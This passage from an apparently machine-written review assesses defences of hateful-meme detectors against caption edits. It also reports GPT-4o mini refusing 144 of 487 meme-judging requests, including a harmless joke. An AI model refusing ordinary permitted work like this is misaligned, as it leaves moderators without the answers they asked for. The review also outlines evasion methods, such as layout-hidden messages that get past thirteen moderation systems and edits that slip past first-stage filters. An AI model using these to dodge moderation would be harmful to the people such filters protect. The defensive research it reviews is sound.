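| Strong pixel swapping everywhere | +0.2 | −0.5 | +5.1 |
| Speckle and "LOVE" | −1.0 | −4.8 | −2.0 |
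| Average of all nine alterations | +2.5 | −2.3 | +0.9 |

The combination helped on two datasets and failed on MAMI. It also failed on all three datasets against newsprint and against speckle combined with "LOVE". Contrastive learning alone lowered the average score on every dataset.

The largest gain was 6.4 points, for UNITER on Hateful Memes data with the tiny "LOVE" added. The word had lowered UNITER's score by only 0.1 points, so the extra training probably made the detector better at classifying memes in general, although Aggarwal and colleagues don't report its score on unaltered ones. Their figures imply that the defended detector scored about 69.8 on memes with the tiny word and 60.0 on memes with the newsprint effect, compared with 63.4 and 60.2 for the undefended detector. The defence therefore improved the score on lightly altered memes but not on heavily distorted ones.

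On HarMeme, the average gain of 0.9 points is small compared with the roughly ten points lost to the alterations. The 3.5-point gain on blurred captions is more relevant to caption edits, but with only 354 test memes, much of it could be due to chance.

Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the defence failed on MAMI because the dataset's images are poor quality. UNITER's high starting score on MAMI could explain the failure equally well, because the gain shrank as the original score rose from 64 on Hateful Memes to 79 on HarMeme and 85 on MAMI. Three datasets aren't enough to separate the two explanations. The researchers also describe every test alteration as new to the detector, but the training copies already included blur and random noise.

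A CLIP-based detector would need training copies altered in ways other than random capitals and mirroring. CLIP's text encoder ignores capitalization, and mirroring a meme also reverses the lettering that the image encoder could otherwise read.

*PP3D* (2025) describes a detector of manipulative web content that also takes an image and its OCR text. Training it on altered images and altered text together made it significantly more robust. However, the researchers edited the text after OCR, so the altered text didn't come from running OCR on the altered images.

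### Harmless captions as training data

In *Labels or Input?*, Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025) made training memes by changing the caption's meaning. They used a language model to find memes in Facebook's data that were hateful only because of their captions. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a harmless caption to suit each picture, and Gemini 2.0 Flash drew a similar picture with the new caption. This produced 2,479 harmless memes. The method would probably not select the skunk meme, because its caption is harmless by itself.

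With the new memes in the training data, a CLIP classifier's accuracy barely changed, from 58.3% to 58.6%, while its weighted F1 (an average that gives larger classes more weight) rose from 47.7 to 51.8. The F1 was well below the accuracy, which suggests that the classifier was weak to begin with and gave most memes the same label. Some of the gain may come from the size of the extended training set, which had about 1,500 more memes.

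Singh and colleagues didn't test misspelled or reworded captions. A detector trained on their memes can learn that a new caption may remove the hate, but to resist evasion it also needs examples where the caption changes and the hate remains. Tong and colleagues describe a set of 10,000 altered PrideMM samples that could provide such examples, but leave training on it to future work.

### Correcting the embedding

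Tong and colleagues added a small network, the Text Denoising Adapter, to MemeBLIP2. It receives the projected text embedding *x* and returns a corrected embedding *y*:

$$g = \sigma(W_g x + b_g)$$

$$y = x + \text{Dropout}\big(s \cdot g \cdot \text{MLP}(\text{LayerNorm}(x))\big)$$

The squashing function σ keeps the gate *g* between 0 and 1. LayerNorm rescales the embedding, the MLP (a few ordinary layers) computes a correction, and the trained number *s* scales it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the correction during training. Because the formula adds the correction to *x*, a gate near 0 leaves the embedding almost unchanged.

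For example, suppose an evading edit has moved a caption embedding from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), the MLP outputs (−0.4, 0.4), and *s* is 0.5. With a gate of 0.9, the adapter returns (0.62, 0.78), which is close to the original embedding. With a gate of 0.1, it returns (0.78, 0.62).

Ideally, the gate would open only for damaged captions. But Tong and colleagues trained the adapter without noisy data, so it had no deliberately damaged captions to learn from. It also can't restore a word that OCR dropped unless the embedding still holds some trace of that word.

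They conclude that the adapter makes MemeBLIP2 the most robust of the three detectors they compared, since it had the smallest relative loss of accuracy. These averages, recalculated from their results, cover the twelve combinations of caption edits and image noise:

| Detector | Accuracy, unedited | Average accuracy, edited | Relative loss | Lowest accuracy | Average AUROC, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
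| MemeBLIP2 | 0.757 | 0.720 | 4.9% | 0.680 | 0.779 |
| MemeBLIP2 with adapter | 0.730 | 0.709 | 2.8% | 0.688 | 0.779 |
| MemeCLIP | 0.744 | 0.713 | 4.2% | 0.664 | 0.812 |

(The paper gives MemeCLIP's relative loss as 3.9%, but its individual results average to 4.2%.)

The adapter lowered accuracy on unedited memes by 2.7 points and on edited ones by 1.1. The relative loss shrank because the detector started from a lower score. A detector that guessed at random would be perfectly robust by that measure. MemeBLIP2 was more accurate without the adapter in nine of the twelve combinations, and its average AUROC was the same either way. The adapter raised the lowest accuracy by only 0.8 points. With 1,003 test memes, these differences are too small to show that the adapter is harmful, and they don't support the claim that it makes MemeBLIP2 the best detector under attack.

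### Averaging over paraphrases

Chai and colleagues had more success with text-only detectors. They use a language model to write several paraphrases of each post, then average the detector's scores for the post and its paraphrases. If a misspelled insult scores 0.2 and its four paraphrases score 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.6 and the detector flags the post.

On a dataset of rumours from Twitter, the most effective of four attacks fooled a BERT classifier with 75% of its edited texts. Adding edited texts to the training data reduced this to 63%. Averaging over paraphrases reduced it to 32% with one classifier and 20% with five.

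Paraphrasing the caption with a language model could help with misspellings if the model recognises the intended words. If OCR has dropped "you", however, every paraphrase starts from the wrong sentence. A paraphrase can also keep the caption's literal meaning but lose its connection to the picture, so the model would need the picture as well. For example, "Your perfume is lovely today" is a reasonable paraphrase of the skunk caption when it appears over roses, but it weakens the joke when the picture shows a skunk.

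### Comparing the two copies of the caption

The second copy of the caption, in the pixel path, suggests another defence. If the OCR string doesn't match the lettering that the image encoder picks up, something has gone wrong. (Switching off the encoder's text heads, as in Dyslexify, would largely remove this second copy.) The comparison would work for some edits but not others:

| What happens to the caption | Text path | Pixel path | Do they disagree? |
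|---|---|---|---|
| Light blur defeats only OCR | wrong or missing words | original words | yes |
| Heavy blur defeats both | wrong or missing words | unreadable lettering | no reliable comparison |
| Someone draws a misspelling, paraphrase or code word | edited words | edited words | no, if OCR reads them correctly |
| A researcher edits only the string | edited words | original words | yes |

The comparison would do very well in experiments like Tong and colleagues', but on a platform it would miss any redrawn caption that OCR reads correctly.

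Measuring the disagreement is also difficult. *Unleashing the Potential of Consistency Learning* (2025) uses mismatches between text and image to find manipulated media. But a meme's picture and caption often don't match, so a defence has to compare two readings of the words instead. *MirrorCheck* (2024) applies a similar principle to images. It uses a generator to turn a model's description back into a picture, then compares that picture with the original.

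Comparing the output of two OCR programs could help detect altered captions, but the programs make so many errors on ordinary memes that they would often disagree about unaltered captions too. Suppose 10 memes in 1,000 have altered captions, and the comparison flags 80% of those and 30% of the rest. It would flag 8 altered memes and 297 unaltered ones. A disagreement would therefore be better used to trigger a third OCR program or a human review than to remove a meme.

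The nearest tested method comes from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. Their detectors take three inputs, and a small network estimates which one, if any, someone has altered. The fused result is

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i\, e_i$$

where $e_1$ to $e_3$ each combine the inputs while leaving out one of them, and $e_4$ combines all three. The weights $o_1$ to $o_3$ are the probabilities that the omitted input is the altered one, and $o_4$ is the probability that all three are intact.

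A new fusion step for combining pictures, sound and transcript was tested as a defence on video reviews of films. Replacing one word per sentence in the transcript cut the accuracy of ordinary concatenation from 79.8% to 39.5%. With the new fusion step, accuracy under attack was 66.1%, close to the 69.8% of a detector that never used the transcript.

With three inputs, two intact ones can outweigh the altered one. The text and pixel paths are only two inputs, and both come from the same image file, so redrawing the caption changes both. The picture of the skunk can't serve as a third input, because it isn't supposed to convey the same message as the caption. Yang and colleagues found a similar limit in kitchen videos, whose pictures, motion and sound overlap less. Their network recognised unaltered inputs as unaltered only 67% of the time, compared with 95% for the film reviews. No published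 study appears to have tested comparing the text and pixel paths on edited hateful memes.

### Attackers who know the defence

None of the meme studies tested its defence against an attacker who had adapted to it. Aggarwal et al. and Tong et al. each applied the same kinds of alteration with and without their defences, and Singh et al. tested no attack.

Some defences outside meme detection have faced harder tests. Yang and colleagues designed their attacks with full knowledge of the new fusion step, but altered only one input at a time. In *TopoReformer*, Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025) used attacks meant to adapt to defences to test a filter that cleans images before OCR, but their images were single handwritten characters from standard collections, which are much simpler than captions over photographs. Chai and colleagues assume the attacker knows the detector, but used four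 existing attacks, none designed to defeat paraphrasing. As early as 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues designed misspellings to avoid correction by spell checkers.

Bitton and colleagues asked cybersecurity specialists to get hateful text past their normaliser. The specialists used only their own knowledge for half of the session and had the normaliser's code for the other half. On the resulting 98 texts, hate classifiers scored 39.5% on average without the normaliser and 41.3% with it. This gain of 1.8 points is very small compared with the gains on automatic edits, though Bitton and colleagues describe the protection as sufficient. Many of the texts contained typos or symbols in place of letters, which the rules often don't cover. On a meme, a paraphrase or code word would avoid the rules just as easily, and it would also pass a comparison of the two paths.

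## Do large multimodal models resist caption edits better?

The few published tests don't show that large multimodal models resist caption edits better than CLIP-based classifiers, although there are good reasons to expect them to. Such a model answers written questions about an image in text. Given the skunk meme, it can copy out the caption, work out that "you" supposedly smell like a skunk, and explain its verdict. A misspelling such as "smelll" should also affect it less than it affects CLIP's text encoder, because its language model learned from huge amounts of text, including typos.

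### From picture to verdict

*Beyond Hate* (2026) describes the usual design, in which an image encoder turns the picture into visual tokens and a language model processes them together with the tokens of the written question. Hate-CLIPper's fusion step receives a single vector for the whole picture, whereas a large multimodal model receives one for each patch, so more detail about the lettering can reach the language model. Bhaskar and colleagues give a figure of about 576 vectors for a picture of 336 × 336 pixels cut into patches 14 pixels wide (24 × 24).

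Large multimodal models still often use CLIP as their image encoder. *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection* (Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP and IDEFICS uses OpenCLIP. If the encoder can't recognize a blurred word, the language model can only predict it from the context.

Many researchers also paste the OCR text into the question, so an edited caption can still reach the model as text. When Rizwan and colleagues did this with their simplest question, IDEFICS's accuracy on 500 Hateful Memes examples rose from 53.2% to 58.0%, but the larger LLaVA-1.5's fell from 56.0% to 54.8%. None of their five models got above 61% with any wording of the question.

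A generated "yes" or "no" is only a verdict, but an operator can also get a score from the model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, an account of video moderation at TikTok, take the model's raw scores for the two words, $\ell_Y$ and $\ell_N$, and compute

$$p_Y = \frac{e^{\ell_Y}}{e^{\ell_Y} + e^{\ell_N}}$$

Raw scores of 2 and 1 give 0.73. The operator can then set a threshold, just as with a CLIP-based detector.

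The explanations that large multimodal models write are useful to human reviewers, but they are weak evidence of how a model reached its verdict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines such explanations of verdicts on memes and lists errors including correct verdicts with flawed reasoning, oversensitivity to keywords and failure to detect coded hate.

### GPT-4.1 with edited captions

Tong and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through the same caption edits as MemeCLIP, again leaving the pictures clean. The miss and false alarm rates below are estimates, made from accuracy and F1 in the same way as the earlier ones for MemeCLIP:

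| Caption string | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 misses | GPT-4.1 false alarms | MemeCLIP misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.738 | 38% | 15% | 30% |
| Typos | 0.720 | 38% | 18% | 32% |
| "HotFlip" | 0.748 | 33% | 18% | 35% |
| Trigger phrases | 0.736 | 38% | 15% | 32% |
| Back-translation | 0.732 | 38% | 16% | 31% |

The estimates for GPT-4.1 agree with the AUROCs that Tong and colleagues report. If a model gives only verdicts, its AUROC equals the average of the share of hateful memes it catches and the share of harmless memes it passes. For unedited captions, the estimates give (0.62 + 0.85)/2, or about 0.735, which is the reported AUROC. The other four rows match to within 0.001. The match also means that GPT-4.1's AUROC isn't comparable with MemeCLIP's 0.834, which comes from graded scores.

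GPT-4.1 was steady when captions were edited, but on unedited memes it was no more accurate than the small detectors and missed more hateful memes than MemeCLIP did. Typos lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points, close to MemeCLIP's 2.2-point drop. The typos didn't help hateful memes evade GPT-4.1, though, because its entire loss in accuracy came from false alarms.

Tong and colleagues call the gain under HotFlip "anti-fragile" and suggest that breaking up misleading wording helped the model reach a better conclusion. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 flagged more memes of both kinds. By these estimates, it caught about 26 more hateful memes and wrongly flagged about 16 more harmless ones, a net gain of about 10 correct classifications out of 1,003. On unedited captions, it had missed far more hateful memes than it had wrongly flagged harmless ones, so flagging more memes overall was likely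 to help.

The gain may also be due to chance. If 42 verdicts changed and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 16 would occur about one time in six. All three kinds of image noise also raised GPT-4.1's accuracy, by 0.2 to 1.0 points. Noise seldom makes a picture more informative, so differences of about a point probably mean little here.

As with MemeCLIP, the original caption was still on the picture, so the test can't show what GPT-4.1 would do with a redrawn one.

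### Unusual lettering and false alarms

The memes that Bhaskar and colleagues made include disguised text, but they have no plain versions for comparison. Two of OpenAI's smaller models did badly on them. GPT-4.1-mini's macro-F1 was 52.4, compared with 70.0 on the Hateful Memes data, and GPT-5-mini's was 50.2, compared with 73.6. Two-thirds of the new test memes are hateful, so a coin toss would score about 49.

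Altered fonts and capitals were the largest source of false alarms for every model whose errors the researchers analysed. They think the damaged text loses its harmless sense but keeps the name of a group, which is enough to trigger the classifier. This explanation fits the extra false alarms GPT-4.1 raised on captions with typos. Most misses came from captions whose friendly or polite wording hides an insult.

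However, the evidence about fonts rests on few memes. The researchers made ten versions of each meme, one for each target group, so GPT-5-mini's cluster of 39 font-related false alarms could come from as few as four originals.

Bhaskar and colleagues also found a cheap way to raise the scores. They kept the model frozen and added a trained vector to its internal state at every layer:

$$h'_l = h_l + c\,\alpha_l v_l$$

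Here $h_l$ is the state at layer *l*, $v_l$ is the added vector, $\alpha_l$ is a trained number that scales it, and *c* sets the overall strength. With 500 training memes, the macro-F1 of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, rose from 46.0 to 72.8. Its main cluster of font-related false alarms had 14 cases, compared with 44 when the model had only worked examples in its prompt. But the training memes covered the same kinds of disguise as the test memes, so the gain doesn't show that the model would handle a new kind.

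### Large models trained on memes

A large model doesn't automatically beat a small one even on unedited memes. Mei and colleagues compared several ways of using Qwen2-VL-7B on the Hateful Memes data with their own CLIP-based method, RGCL:

| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RGCL, based on CLIP | 87.0 | 78.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B without training on memes | 71.9 | 63.2% |
| The same with four examples in the prompt | 71.5 | 63.8% |
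| The same after ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3 | 78.6% |
| The same after two-stage training | 91.1 | 82.1% |

The two-stage method is called RA-HMD. In the first stage, the model learns to generate the word "benign" or "hateful", while a small classifier learns to predict the same label from the model's last internal state. The second stage freezes the large model and trains only the small added layers, using RGCL's contrastive loss. Accuracy rises to within about three points of the 84.7% that trained annotators reached. On PrideMM the advantage over RGCL is smaller, at 78.1% against 76.3%.

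Well-chosen examples can replace some of this training. Mei and colleagues list an accuracy of 65.0% for GPT-4o on the Hateful Memes data. In *PEST*, Rizwan, Swain and colleagues (2026) reached a macro-F1 of 80.3 with the same model by showing it similar memes, each with its label, a machine-written description and a human-written explanation. They chose these memes by comparing embeddings from SigLIP, an encoder much like CLIP. An edit that moves a meme's embedding could therefore change which examples the large model receives, even if the model reads the caption correctly.

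There is little evidence on how fine-tuned large models respond to attacks. In *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, the final version of the two-stage work, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that their method withstands adversarial attacks better than ordinary fine-tuning does. That result favours their way of training a large model, but it doesn't establish that a model trained either way is harder to evade than a CLIP-based detector.

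Rewording a caption may also make large models less accurate. Wang, Ashraf and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, found that these models performed worse when memes were translated before detection and better when prompted in the meme's own language. A translator tries to keep the literal meaning but may lose a slur, a pun or a cultural reference. Translation by the operator isn't evasion by the person posting, but the result shows that these models depend on more than a caption's literal content.

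### When the model refuses to answer

A general-purpose model may also refuse to judge a meme at all. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) sent this OpenAI model 500 memes from the Hateful Memes training set, each with its caption as text. Of the 487 usable responses, 144 were refusals. One refused meme was a harmless joke about India since independence.

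To find the cause, they sent the 144 images again without the caption string and asked the model only to analyse the picture. It refused 72 and answered 72. They attribute the repeated refusals to an image filter and, by elimination, the earlier refusals of the other 72 to a text filter. They conclude that both filters act before the model can process the words and picture together. Neither the words nor the picture in the skunk meme should trigger such a filter, but many hateful memes contain a word or a face that could.

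The experiment doesn't cleanly separate words from pictures, because the captions were still on the images. That text could have caused some of the 72 "visual" refusals. In the other 72 cases, the model accepted an image with the same words on it, so the words alone may not have been the cause. The request also changed from a five-step judgement about hate to a neutral question. The even split is therefore poor evidence of two separate filters, though the refusals did occur.

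The study's accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. A table labelled as excluding refusals shows 113 hateful memes caught, 12 missed, and 104 false alarms, but its cells add up to 487, which is the total with refusals included. If refusals count as "hateful" verdicts, they make up 144 of the 217 flags. A platform that treated refusals as violations would remove many harmless memes, while one that treated them as passes would let through some of the worst ones.

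### Text that people see and software misses

*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger weakness in text moderation. The researchers hid harmful messages inside harmless text, using spacing, emphasis and layout to make the hidden words stand out to a human reader. They tested the attack on thirteen widely used moderation systems, both commercial services and open models. With only three queries to a detector, the attack kept detection below 1%, while people recognised more than 86% of the hidden messages.

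These systems process text as a sequence of tokens, which loses most of the layout. A multimodal model that receives a meme as a picture also receives the size, colour and position of the letters, so it might detect what a text system misses, but the study didn't test this. The result is more relevant to the text path, because OCR also turns a layout into a sequence of words. If the OCR output runs the hidden words together with the harmless ones around them, the text encoder has much the same problem as the thirteen systems did.

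### Cheap filters first

Even a large model that read every edited caption correctly could help only with the memes it received, and running one on every post is expensive. In *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached 81.1% accuracy on harmful memes by giving large models step-by-step guidance, but they excluded some newer models because a single answer could take over two minutes.

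TikTok moderates videos in stages, according to Wang and colleagues. The first stage compares each new video's embedding with the embeddings of stored high-risk videos and passes on only those that are similar enough, which removes 97.5% of the traffic. A fine-tuned LLaVA model classifies the rest, using 1.5% of the compute needed to run it on every video. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the number of automatic actions rose by 41% and precision by 19%.

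If the first stage passes on a share $r_1$ of the hateful posts and the second catches a share $r_2$ of those, the system as a whole catches

$$r_1 \times r_2$$

Suppose the first stage passes 80 of 100 hateful memes to the large model, which catches 90% of those it receives. The system then catches 72. If caption edits reduce the number passed on from 80 to 50, the system catches 45 with the large model's 90% rate unchanged, and would catch only 50 even if the large model were perfect.

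Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their first stage can miss violations. Their main accuracy figures don't measure how often this happens, because they drew the 50,000 test videos from those the first stage had passed to the large model. The large model's best F1 on these videos was 61.3, compared with 36.8 for an older classifier. They worked with videos and did not test edited captions, but a first stage that relies on similar embeddings could plausibly miss a meme if an edited caption moved its embedding away from the stored examples.

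Sending difficult cases to human reviewers doesn't solve this problem either. In the tiered systems that Yang and colleagues describe, reviewers receive the posts that the software classifies with low confidence. A successful edit can make the software classify a hateful post as harmless with high confidence, and then nobody reviews it.

OCR also remains part of newer systems. *UNIVID* (2026) presents a video moderation system in which a large model writes a description of each video. A fusion network then combines this description with OCR text, the title and the output of small models trained on particular policies. An OCR error affects only one of these inputs, so the description might still convey what the caption said if the large model read and included it.

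To measure first-stage misses, an operator has to review a random sample of the posts the first stage discarded. In the example with edited captions, the 9,750 discarded memes include 50 hateful ones, so reviewers would find about five hateful memes in every thousand they checked.
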